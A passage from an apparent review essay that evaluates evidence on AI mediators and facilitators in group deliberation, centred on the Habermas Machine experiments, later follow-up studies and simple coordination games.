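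The study doesn't show how long the changes lasted, because participants gave their final ratings in the same session, about an hour after the first ones, and no follow-up is reported. Nobody had anything at stake, and screening the questions had probably removed some of the disputes where people are least willing to change their positions. The results are good evidence that opinions shifted during a session, but they can't show whether people would keep to an agreement.

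### Reading opinions without a mediator

To test whether the groups would have converged just from members learning what the others thought, the team recruited another 372 people in 75 groups. They wrote opinions as before, but then read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their group agreement fell by half a point, a change too small to distinguish from zero. It differed significantly from the change in the mediated groups.

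This is one of the most useful results in the study because it makes it unlikely that people's views converged just because they answered the same question twice or saw that others disagreed with them. Something about reading and judging a shared text helped bring their views closer.

The experiments don't show that the Habermas Machine works better than a discussion, the usual alternative to an AI mediator, because none of the seven included a group that simply talked. People in the "unmediated" condition read each other's paragraphs but couldn't reply, ask what someone meant or offer a concession.

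The experiments also didn't compare the machine with a neutral summary, which would be the most direct test of the summarization hypothesis. In such a test, a third set of groups would read a plain, accurate account of who thought what, written without trying to win their approval. The effect would come from summarizing if those groups also converged by eight points, and from the search for an acceptable statement if they stayed as divided as the people who read separate opinions. The team came closer when it tested the machine with parts removed, but participants were still judging statements written for the group.

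The experiment with human mediators offers a partial substitute. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that the convergence may come from caucus mediation itself rather than from anything special about the AI. *habermas machine* likewise reports that the human mediators increased group agreement about as much as the machine did. It calls the mediators untrained, although the *Science* article describes their training in writing group statements.

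If this is right, groups can converge without a reward model that predicts each member's ranking, unless the amateurs were making similar predictions themselves. They can also converge without critiques, since this experiment had no critique round. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis selected rounds in which the group liked the human's statement, and the members of those groups had also read the machine's statement. Reading the machine's statement could therefore have caused some of the convergence in rounds the human won. The experiment needed a comparison with groups that saw only a human statement to settle this.

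### The virtual citizens' assembly

The 200 representative participants took part in a separate experiment in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected them to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region, but not by past votes or political views. They discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly one-hour sessions, following the same procedure as the main cohorts.

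Assembly participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as people from the crowdsourcing platform had, and group agreement rose again. This answers the concern that the earlier results depended on recruiting people who do paid tasks online. But the replication is narrower than the abstract implies, because the team didn't repeat the comparison with human mediators or the control in which people only read each other's opinions. To check the mediator comparison, the team instead reweighted its convenience sample to correct for demographic imbalance, and got similar results.

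The citizens' assembly was closer to the deliberation phase alone, conducted in writing, than to a full assembly. A full assembly normally hears from experts and establishes facts before members deliberate. This one had neither stage, and its members never met.

Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could test whether separate groups moved in the same direction, which they couldn't do in the earlier experiments. A group can become less divided by moving toward either side, so if each group settles on its own compromise, the population as a whole may not shift. Separate groups moving in the same direction would be a little closer to what Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, expected of rational discussion. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of such shifts on five questions.

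| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |

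The P value is the probability of a shift at least this large if deliberation had no real effect. It refers to the change in the full ratings, not just in the share who agreed. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine questions, so the three marginal results could include a false alarm. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but not by a statistically significant amount. The questions on the retirement age and the value of the internet were also not among the five with evidence of a shift.

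Less than half of participants favoured the asylum and national pride proposals at the start, and more than half did at the end. A process that only amplified the starting majority would not produce these shifts. The two proposals also appeal to different parts of the political spectrum, which counts against a simple left-wing or right-wing slant.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the same language model wrote the statements for every group. If it tended to give better arguments for one side, separate groups would move in the same direction without having reasoned their way there. The researchers found no significant relationship between the way the machine's statements leaned and how far groups moved in that direction. But they measured only the position each statement took, not how convincing its arguments for each side were. A statement exactly in the middle can still persuade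 people towards one side if it gives that side's best argument and the other side's second best.

There was also no parallel assembly without the machine. Two hundred similar people who discussed the nine questions among themselves, or just answered them twice, would have provided a baseline. All five shifts were towards agreeing with the proposal as worded, and without a baseline it is hard to say how much of this came from deliberation and how much from a general tendency to agree more the second time. The childcare question went the other way, so such a tendency can't fully explain the results.

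### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication, either in another country or with a newer model. Tessler and colleagues see no reason why the results should depend on anything distinctive about the UK, but acknowledge that this is untested. In their 2026 paper, they write that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. The main figures therefore still come from 2023 experiments with fine-tuned versions of a 2022 model. A current model might beat amateur writers by much more than 56 to 44. It is less clear whether it would also bring groups closer together, since human mediators seem to have done that about as well as the machine.

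Other experiments test related systems. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) also compared AI with novice human mediators and found that AI was better at reducing negative emotion, but its participants were settling a dispute rather than endorsing a statement. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of four in the Netherlands discuss climate policy with an AI that either looked for common ground or introduced missing points of view. The AI that looked for common ground risked pushing members further in the direction their group already favoured. The study had only 16 participants, all students on one master's course, so this result is weak evidence until a larger study tests it.

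The closest large follow-up isn't independent, because it also comes from Google DeepMind. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 879 people into groups of three to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. Each member privately proposed a split, chatted with the group for five minutes, and then proposed a split again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations, so members had an incentive to seek agreement, which participants in the earlier experiments did not have.

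One of the two experiments compared three AI models from 2025 as facilitators. The other, with 675 people, tested two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. In one style, the facilitator mainly summarized the discussion. In the other, it stepped in when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. Neither style produced significantly more consensus than having no facilitator, though the differences favoured facilitation. Participants still preferred having a facilitator.

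This doesn't contradict the 2024 results. The facilitators joined a live chat and didn't draft statements, predict anyone's ranking or hold a vote. The task was also easy, because people who disagree about how to split money between two good causes have less to overcome than people who disagree about asylum. In the first round, the median consensus score after discussion was already 91.1 out of 100, which left little room for improvement.

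But the charity study compares groups that had AI help with groups that could talk freely, which the earlier experiments did not do. It also shows that people can prefer an AI-assisted process even when it doesn't measurably increase their agreement. It is therefore risky to infer that the Habermas Machine helped a group cooperate because people liked its statements, and the measured changes in opinion matter more as evidence.

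Parisi and colleagues also found that facilitators could change a decision without changing how much people agreed. The average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarizing facilitator than with none, and 5.5 points lower with the more active one. Judging by the transcripts, facilitators often seemed to give members' unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. The finding is exploratory, but it means even a facilitator that mostly restates what people say may influence where their money goes.

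## Tests of whether the statements are more than summaries

Groups endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements and became somewhat less divided, but good summaries alone might have had the same effect. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critical study of language models in public debate, suggests that the model may just have found a framing acceptable enough to everyone, which gives only the appearance of common ground. The paper calls the 2024 result "underdetermined" because the evidence fits more than one explanation.

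That is a fair criticism of the approval ratings, but the builders also removed parts of their system, withheld opinions and critiques from it, and measured whose views its statements reflected.

### Removing parts of the system

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest performs. If the summarization hypothesis is right, the machine should perform almost as well without its predicted rankings and vote.

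Tessler and colleagues ran ablations in their three main cohorts to test how much the reward model and fine-tuning contributed. In their 2026 paper, they report that the simulated election (the predicted rankings and the vote together) contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. This is probably the best evidence so far against the hypothesis that the statements are only summaries.

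However, it doesn't show that the machine has to account for how the members differ. Picking the best of 16 drafts helps even if the reward model only recognizes good writing, because a clear draft will get a higher predicted score from all five members. One of the reward model's extra training tasks was to recognize which statements participants had rated as high in quality. A simple check would be to give the reward model another group's opinions and let it choose among the same drafts. If members endorsed that choice as strongly as the one based on their own opinions, the predictions would not be capturing their individual views.

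In the 2022 study, by contrast, fine-tuning seemed to matter more than selection. Bakker and colleagues compared their full system with versions that lacked the selection step or used a prompted model without fine-tuning. Groups preferred the full system to the prompted versions more than 70 percent of the time, but its lead over the fine-tuned model without selection was much smaller. For a statement with an even chance of reaching a given level of agreement, the study's estimates imply that each change would raise that chance as follows.

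| Change to the 2022 system | New chance | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three worked examples to the prompt | 51% | No |
| Fine-tuning the model on well-rated statements | 60% | Yes |
| Choosing among 16 drafts by predicted agreement | 53% | Yes |

Most of the gain in 2022 therefore came from learning to write better statements, as the summarization hypothesis predicts. Selection mattered more in the 2024 machine, perhaps because of its newly trained reward model or its different voting rule. Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred their system's statements. Those statements also received more "excellent" ratings for quality, and may simply have been more sensible or better written.

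Two of their other results count a little against the hypothesis. The selection step raised agreement among each group's strongest dissenters as well as average agreement. The reward model also predicted people's preferences better than simple measures of how many words a statement shared with a person's opinion, including ROUGE, a standard score for summaries. So people weren't just looking for their own words, but a good summary can paraphrase those words and still score low on these measures.

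### Predicting reactions with general-purpose models

The machine's small reward model predicted rankings better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, so in 2024 a large, fluent model did not automatically have this skill. The comparison did not test how well Gemini would have written group statements.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested the same skill on a larger scale and with newer models. It collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions and had five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it reflected their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. This collection is called DeliberationBank.

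They then trained a small model to predict a person's ratings from the question, that person's opinion and the summary. The Habermas Machine's reward model performs nearly the same task. The small model's predictions of how well a summary reflected a person's view had a correlation of 0.50 with the real ratings, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5 given five examples in its prompt. For informativeness, the correlations were 0.45 for the small model and 0.12 for GPT-5.

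The trained model therefore still did better than GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, though newer models now exist and might match it. Even the trained model was far from accurate, since a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest is probably noise in the ratings. When Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, about three in ten participants were too inconsistent to pass the reliability check.

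The Habermas Machine can do more than summarize, but it is unclear how much this ability improves the final text.

### Leaving people out

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether their system's statements simply had general appeal, much as a horoscope seems to fit most readers. They had it write some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling anyone, and then all five members rated the statements.

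Members whose opinions the system had left out agreed with the statements less than other members did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups gave similar ratings for how well the statements were written, differing by only 0.10 points, which could be chance.

This is good evidence against the horoscope explanation. It does nothing to the summarization hypothesis, which predicts the same gap.

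The test would be more informative if the writing model still received only four opinions but the system also counted the fifth member's predicted ranking when choosing among the drafts. If the statements are only summaries, this should do little for the fifth member, because the writing model never saw that member's opinion. If the change closed a good part of the 0.47-point gap, the system would be finding drafts that suit a person without restating what that person wrote.

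*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a finer version called knockout regeneration. The system removes one person's contribution, rewrites the statement and checks which clauses have changed. A clause that remains after every removal either rests on several people's views or came from the model itself, so the method could help find additions that nobody asked for. The proposal has no results yet. Language models also vary their wording between attempts, so each removal would need many repetitions to distinguish its effect from chance.

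### What the critiques add

In the three main cohorts, members preferred the statement revised after their critiques over the initial winner in 68, 64 and 66 percent of choices. The preference remained after Tessler and colleagues controlled for statement length.

In this comparison, people may have favoured the later statement because they had just spent time writing a critique and wanted to feel that the effort was worthwhile. The team therefore ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the statements they then ranked came from a version of the machine that had not received them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, and this result, too, held when the analysis controlled for length.

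So the critiques themselves improved the statements. They would also help a summarizer, because they add material and identify what the draft got wrong. Any competent editor with five sets of notes could write a version the group liked better.

A more revealing test would compare the machine's revision with one that leaves the proposal unchanged and only acknowledges the complaints, in sentences such as "some of us worry about the cost". If members liked both equally, they would be rewarding the statement for showing that someone had listened. Showing this may help people cooperate, but it requires no new idea about how to settle the disagreement.

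### How much weight the minority gets

To find out whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues again used their scale from disagreement to agreement. They had built it with a sentence encoder, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. These numbers can be treated as a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. For each question, the team marked one point for a sentence that agrees with the proposal, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and another for a sentence that rejects it. They then scored each opinion or group statement by how far along the line between these two points it fell. The score does not reflect anything else in the text, including most of its reasoning.

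The team then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would produce a statement's position. Suppose the line runs from 0 (against) to 100 (for), with the majority's opinions at 80 and the minority's at 20. A statement at 50 would give the two sides equal weight, and one at 80 would ignore the minority.

In groups that started out divided, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. In the example, the statement would start at about 63 and move to about 58 after the critiques, a modest shift towards the minority.

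These figures are evidence that the machine doesn't simply side with the majority. They don't count against the summarization hypothesis, because an accurate summary of five opinions should give each side about its share. The later shift is also consistent with summarization. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority and so draws critiques from the minority. Anyone summarizing the opinions and critiques together would then have more minority material to include.

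The bigger difficulty is that the method can't distinguish a weighted compromise from a new option that serves both sides. In the fence example, suppose one neighbour wants it two metres high and the other wants one metre. A fence of a metre and a half would leave both partly disappointed. But the first neighbour may want privacy on the patio, while the second wants sun on a vegetable bed further down the garden. A fence that is two metres high for the half beside the patio and one metre for the rest would give both what they want. Its average height is also a metre and a half, so someone who recorded only the average height couldn't tell the two solutions apart.

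Negotiation researchers call the better solution *integrative*, because it brings together the parties' reasons instead of splitting the difference between their demands. To find it, someone has to know or guess those reasons, and a person's position on a scale from "for" to "against" gives very little information about them.

For the same reason, it isn't very informative that 96 percent of group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign of compromise, but an integrative proposal would usually fall within the range too. In 2026, they called the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new syntheses that go beyond adding up the initial opinions. In the 2024 article, they put their analysis of novelty in the supplement and don't claim in the main text that the machine finds options nobody had raised.

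### How ordinary summaries treat unusual views

Studies of plain summarization help set a baseline for judging the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 language models on summarizing up to 300 opinions at a time, and used a trained model to estimate how well each summary represented each opinion. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions with unusual content scored 0.036 lower than the rest, compared with a difference of only 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of opinions.

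The gap was about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale participants used. It was similar for all 18 models, so choosing a more capable model did little to remove it. The researchers also asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower, or about two thirds of a point. On how AI had changed their lives, the difference was about 0.02.

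Few people both held an unusual opinion and felt that they were in the minority. One person with an unusual opinion used AI to help ferment kombucha, but did not feel in the minority nationally. Another wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed. This view was fairly common, but the person thought most people would disagree with it.

The kombucha example also suggests that some of the gap is harmless. A short summary of a thousand opinions on AI should leave out kombucha, and whoever mentioned it would probably not object. The estimates are uncertain too, because they come from a model whose predictions correlated at about 0.48 overall with people's ratings. If the model is least accurate on unusual opinions, its errors could cause some of the gap.

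Still, the results suggest that summaries don't automatically give minorities their fair share. This makes the Habermas Machine's proportional weighting a little more impressive, although the comparison is loose. The machine worked with five opinions rather than hundreds, and Tessler and colleagues defined the minority as the smaller side of a yes-or-no question.

The same study shows that plain summaries are a strong baseline. The best models' summaries had estimated ratings of about 4 out of 5, averaged over the four qualities, and the worst model's were around 3.4. Scores rose until the models had about 100 opinions, then levelled off. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues raised a related worry that, with very large groups, their own system might win endorsement by writing short, bland statements with little content.

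Researchers can't avoid the cost of human judges by having a chatbot grade the results. Without examples in the prompt, general-purpose models' ratings never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings, which is a reason to discount evidence that rests on automatic scores alone. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, for example, a simpler method that kept the best of several drafts beat a Habermas-style system on automatic measures at every number of drafts tested, but human readers might have preferred the Habermas-style system.

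### The missing experiment

None of these studies had people compare a mediator's statement with a neutral summary of the same opinions, or with a serious human attempt at an integrative proposal. An experiment could make both comparisons by preparing all three texts for each group.

The Habermas Machine, or a version built on a current model, would write a group statement in the usual way. Its writing model would also write the neutral summary. An experienced human mediator would read the same opinions and propose something that served both sides' reasons for their views. All three texts should be the same length, say 120 words, because length affected the ratings in 2024. One editor should also put them into the same style so that participants can't tell who wrote which.

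Each group would first read only one of the three texts, chosen at random, and members would rate their positions before and after reading it. This would avoid the problem in the 2024 comparison with human mediators, where members read both statements. Each group would then see all three texts and say which it would accept as a decision.

The choice of questions matters as much as the design, because some political questions may have no integrative solution. On those questions, a tie between the three texts would show very little. The researchers could write cases that they know have an integrative solution, as with the fence, and give each participant private reasons to find that solution attractive. Because participants would be arguing from reasons that aren't their own, the experiment should also include some ordinary policy questions.

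If the summarization hypothesis is right, the machine's statement should do about as well as the neutral summary, and both should lose to the human proposal in cases with a hidden solution. If the machine's statement beat the summary without containing any new option, the explanation in *The Deliberative Deficit*, that the statement succeeds because its framing is acceptable, would look more likely. If the machine regularly found the hidden solution and people chose it over the summary, that would be strong evidence against the summarization hypothesis.

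The experiment need not be very large. About 540 independent comparisons would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference of 56 to 44, the machine's margin over the amateur mediators. With groups of five, that would take around 110 discussions, or somewhat more in practice because members of the same group tend to judge alike. The 3,211 participants in the 2022 study received about £46,000 in total. The main expense would probably be the mediators, who would have to write more than a hundred proposals good enough to make the comparison fair.

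## Experiments with AI help inside live conversations

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. In other experiments, participants talk to each other and reach any conclusion themselves, while AI supports the conversation. An assistant may suggest better wording for a message, a chatbot may prepare people for a discussion, or software may run the meeting. These experiments usually produce no group statement to judge, so the question is whether a better conversation leaves people more able to act together.

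### Rewording messages between opponents

In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 people who disagreed about US gun laws for online chats (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner could reasonably see things differently, and one was simply more polite. The sender could use or edit any of them, or send the original. Senders accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

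Afterwards, participants answered five questions about conversation quality, meaning how understood and respected they had felt. Four more questions measured "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect political opponents in general.

Most of the benefit went to the person without the assistant. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. After all four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. But only 44 percent of participants were in chats that lasted that long, and the 6-point figure is reliable only if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed. Argyle and colleagues report tests that support this assumption. The people using the assistant didn't rate their conversations higher, although their reciprocity rose about as much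 as their partners' did.

Participants' views on gun regulation changed slightly, but no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers had predicted this, and welcomed it because they wanted to improve conversations without steering anyone's politics. They found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

Because senders chose among the suggestions, the experiment can't show which kind of rewording worked. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a more general problem, which is that even if an AI opens two conversations in the same way, they soon diverge because people respond differently. Random assignment therefore shows the effect of having the assistant available, but not the effect of any particular thing it wrote.

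It is also unclear how well the partners' feeling of being understood reflects actual understanding. GPT-3 could restate a partner's argument for a sender who had barely read it, and the partner would feel understood even though the sender understood no more than before. Researchers could directly test understanding in the 2020 agenda's sense by asking each person to predict their partner's answers to new questions about guns, then checking the predictions.

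### Reflection before a discussion

AI can also help before a conversation starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. The team was mostly from Google DeepMind and included Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's builders. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

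Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, reflecting in writing on similar questions, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot was instructed to help people state their main reason, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was also instructed not to praise, criticize or persuade. The groups then chatted by text for ten minutes without AI.

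The researchers measured the quality of these discussions with the *Discourse Quality Index*, which Steenbergen and others introduced in 2003 for scoring political debate. It draws on Jürgen Habermas's ideas about what makes a discussion reasonable. In this study's version, each relevant message gets a score on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others said (0) | Responds to it (1) |
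| Level of justification | Gives no reason (0) | Gives two or more complete reasons (3) |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests | Appeals to the common good |
| Respect for affected groups | Only negative remarks (0) | Something explicitly positive (2) |
| Respect for others' demands | Only negative remarks (0) | Something explicitly positive (2) |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them (0) | Explicitly values them (3) |
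| Constructive politics | Holds to a position (0) | Seeks common ground on this policy (2) |

A group's score is the average of the totals for its relevant messages. Li and colleagues compare conditions using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and groups that had reflected in writing (d = 0.27). The groups that had reflected in writing scored no higher than those that had watched the video.

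A d of 0.31 means that about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The raw gain was 0.23 points, on an index where six of the seven dimensions alone can add up to 13. This improvement is too small to spot reliably in a single conversation.

In the 303 groups whose members had disagreed at the start, the benefit compared with the video was d = 0.38. The 88 groups without opposing views showed no visible effect, but that estimate is so imprecise that they could have benefited just as much. The results therefore don't establish that the benefit is larger where people disagree, which would be encouraging because those people are the ones who need help cooperating.

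Constructive politics is the dimension closest to solving a cooperation problem, but the evidence for it is weaker. It rose by d = 0.21 compared with the video and 0.11 compared with written reflection, and either difference could be due to chance. Some individual messages were promising. One participant in the Medicaid discussions suggested that people who were sick or injured do 10 to 15 hours of light volunteering in place of the full requirement. This is the kind of new option covered by the second of the five test questions, though a person came up with it here.

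The clearest gain over written reflection was in how well people justified their positions. This may be because the chatbot was instructed to spend the last minutes helping to summarize the user's view, and was allowed to introduce an argument from the other side. Participants may therefore have entered the discussion with a prepared statement of their case and an objection they hadn't thought of. This explanation is a version of the summarization hypothesis, with the AI summarizing one person's view instead of five people's. A fourth condition, in which a chatbot only tidied up each person's written reflection, would help test this.

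The scores also need some caution because the same Google model, Gemma 4, ran the reflection sessions and scored the discussions, so it might have favoured participants who had picked up its way of arguing. A second Google model largely agreed with its scores for each group (a correlation of 0.88). Human raters also checked 108 messages, and their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 on the 89 messages that both considered relevant. This suggests that the index captures something people recognize, but 108 messages are too few to establish that human raters would have found the same difference between conditions.

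After the reflection stage, chatbot users reported slightly more empathy with opponents (d = 0.15) and a slightly better understanding of their reasons (d = 0.17) than people who had reflected in writing. Most of these differences disappeared once the groups had talked, though chatbot users kept a small advantage in empathy. The researchers suggest that the other participants caught up by having a real discussion.

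Opinions followed a similar pattern. By the end, participants in all three conditions had moved by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but the chatbot users did more of their moving early. Thirty percent of them changed their rating before the discussion, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. During the discussion, the gap between each group's most extreme members narrowed by 0.56 points in the chatbot condition, 0.45 in the written reflection condition and 0.37 in the video condition. Each decline was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the declines differed from one another.

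After written reflection, people held more extreme positions than after the video (d = 0.14) and rated their own understanding of the policy lower. Li and colleagues interpret the lower rating as progress, because people often discover how little they know when they try to explain something. That is plausible, but it makes self-rated understanding hard to interpret. When people give higher ratings of how well they understand their opponents, that may be partly overconfidence.

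### Software in place of a human moderator

*Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on mass online deliberation, distinguished tools that assist human facilitators from algorithms that replace them. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform replaces human facilitators. It was built for Deliberative Polling, James Fishkin's method for finding out what the public would think about an issue under good conditions. A representative sample reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups and puts questions to experts. Participants answer the same survey before and after, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus.

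*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes how the platform runs a video discussion among about ten people. Participants join a queue to speak and get 45 seconds each. The software prompts people who have been quiet, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and takes the group through a list of proposals with arguments for and against. It asks members to vote on whether they have covered a proposal well enough to move on. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. The largest event had 7,863 participants from 32 countries.

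Most of what the platform does requires no understanding of what the participants want. A timer can share out speaking turns, and the group decides when it has heard enough. In the 2020 agenda's terms, the platform is closer to an institution (a set of rules that makes talking easier) than to a mediator.

The best comparison with human moderators comes from Finland. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a trial that randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the automated platform. Participants discussed drug policy and fuel taxes. *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, published by Finland's public innovation fund, Sitra, reports that opinion in all three settings shifted towards more liberal drug laws and against cutting fuel taxes, and that the setting made little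 apparent difference to how participants experienced the discussion. Gelauff and colleagues report that a randomized comparison in Nepal, with an audio-only version of the platform, mostly supports the Finnish findings.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run many discussions cheaply. It is weaker evidence that the software helps people deliberate, because every group in Finland had a moderator of some kind. If the briefing materials and the experts caused most of the change, groups with a poor moderator might have changed as much as groups with a good one.

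A US project on climate policy has a similar limitation. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* compares 962 people who deliberated on the platform with 661 who only answered the surveys. The participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Most Republicans came to support serious action to reduce greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. These shifts could be the basis for a bargain between the parties, but participants didn't have to reach one. The comparison also measures the effect of the whole event, including the reading and the experts, so it can't isolate the moderator's contribution.

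### Which improvements help people act together

A better tone can change how the other side responds. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, a respectful counterargument raised the chance of a high-quality reply by nine percentage points, and a signal of willingness to compromise raised it by five. The two effects were independent, so rewording that only adds courtesy misses the benefit of signaling willingness to compromise.

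More equal speaking time helps if it brings out reasons that would otherwise go unheard, because a group can't design a solution around a concern it doesn't know about. In the fence example, a neighbour who never gets to mention the vegetable bed will probably end up with a fence of a metre and a half. AI can also add missing arguments itself. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot did this even when people knew it was an AI. But even with equal turns and more arguments, a group still has to work out which deal to make.

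Opinion change is hard to interpret. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses two online deliberative polls that together covered 32 countries. In the control groups, which only answered surveys, opinions consistently converged. Among people who deliberated, they sometimes converged and sometimes spread out, depending on the issue. Deliberation more reliably changed who agreed with whom. The measure of this is a rank correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same place in the order from most opposed to most in favour, and falls as people trade places. The correlation was lower for people who deliberated than for the controls on 97 percent of questions in one poll and 93 percent in the other.

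A group can therefore change a lot without becoming any less divided on average. Such change may still help cooperation, because people who have different allies on different issues have more reason to stay on good terms. It also means convergence alone is a poor measure of success, since it can happen without any discussion.

The quality of a joint decision would be the most direct evidence, but the gun-law pairs, the reflection groups and the Finnish participants had nothing to decide together. The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues did end in a decision, though AI facilitators produced no significant gain in consensus. But there is no correct way to divide money between good causes, so the experiment couldn't show whether the decisions were better.

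### When understanding is enough

People can cooperate without agreeing on policy. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that deliberation makes people more tolerant of opposing views and more willing to accept outcomes they didn't want. It also cites research on a "subversion dilemma", in which citizens who value democracy are tempted to abandon its rules because they fear their opponents will do so first. In that research, correcting exaggerated beliefs about opponents increased support for democratic norms.

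A made-up example shows why this can work. Two parties each decide whether to follow the rules. Each gets 3 if both follow them and 1 if both break them. If only one breaks them, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a party thinks the other will follow the rules with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from following them and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from breaking them. Following the rules is better whenever p is above one half.

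If both parties are willing to keep to the rules but each sees only a 40 percent chance that the other will, both will break them. A conversation that raised both estimates to 80 percent would solve the problem, even if the parties still disagreed about guns, taxes and everything else. This would meet the part of the 2020 aim that concerns understanding and communication.

The experiments come close to testing this case, but democratic reciprocity measures a person's own willingness to respect opponents, whereas p is what that person expects from them. Feeling heard by an opponent might well raise p. But if an AI wrote the respectful message and the sender doesn't mean it, the rise is unwarranted, and the party that trusts the message may end up with 0. Researchers using an assistant like the one in the gun-law study should therefore check whether people's expectations of their opponents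 become more accurate as well as more generous.

Understanding also stops being enough if the payoffs change slightly. If breaking the rules alone brings 4 instead of 2, the expected gain from breaking them is 1 + 3p, which is higher than the 3p from keeping them, whatever p is. Each party can understand the other perfectly and still do better by breaking the rules, unless something binds them both.

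## What theory guarantees and rules out when interests conflict

Whether a mediator's words change what people do depends on what each person gains by acting on them. The 2020 agenda illustrates its four capabilities with simple two-person games, and two of those games show fairly precisely what a group statement can achieve when nobody enforces it.

### Two games

In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, each gets 1 if both hunt the stag, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 0. As with the two parties deciding whether to follow the rules, each hunter's choice depends on p, the probability that the other will cooperate, as that hunter estimates it. The expected payoff from hunting the stag is p − 1.2(1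 − p), which is more than 0 only if p is above about 55 percent. If both hunters' estimates are below that, both hunt hare.

A mediator could solve this problem by asking both hunters to endorse a single statement, "we will hunt the stag". If both endorse it, each can expect the other to turn up, and then neither gains by staying away. A hunter who plans to hunt hare has no reason to endorse it falsely, because he gets 0 whatever the other does. But each must know that the other has endorsed it, so a tool meant to coordinate people would have to show them each other's endorsements. The statement must also name an action, because endorsing "cooperation is important" would not change p.

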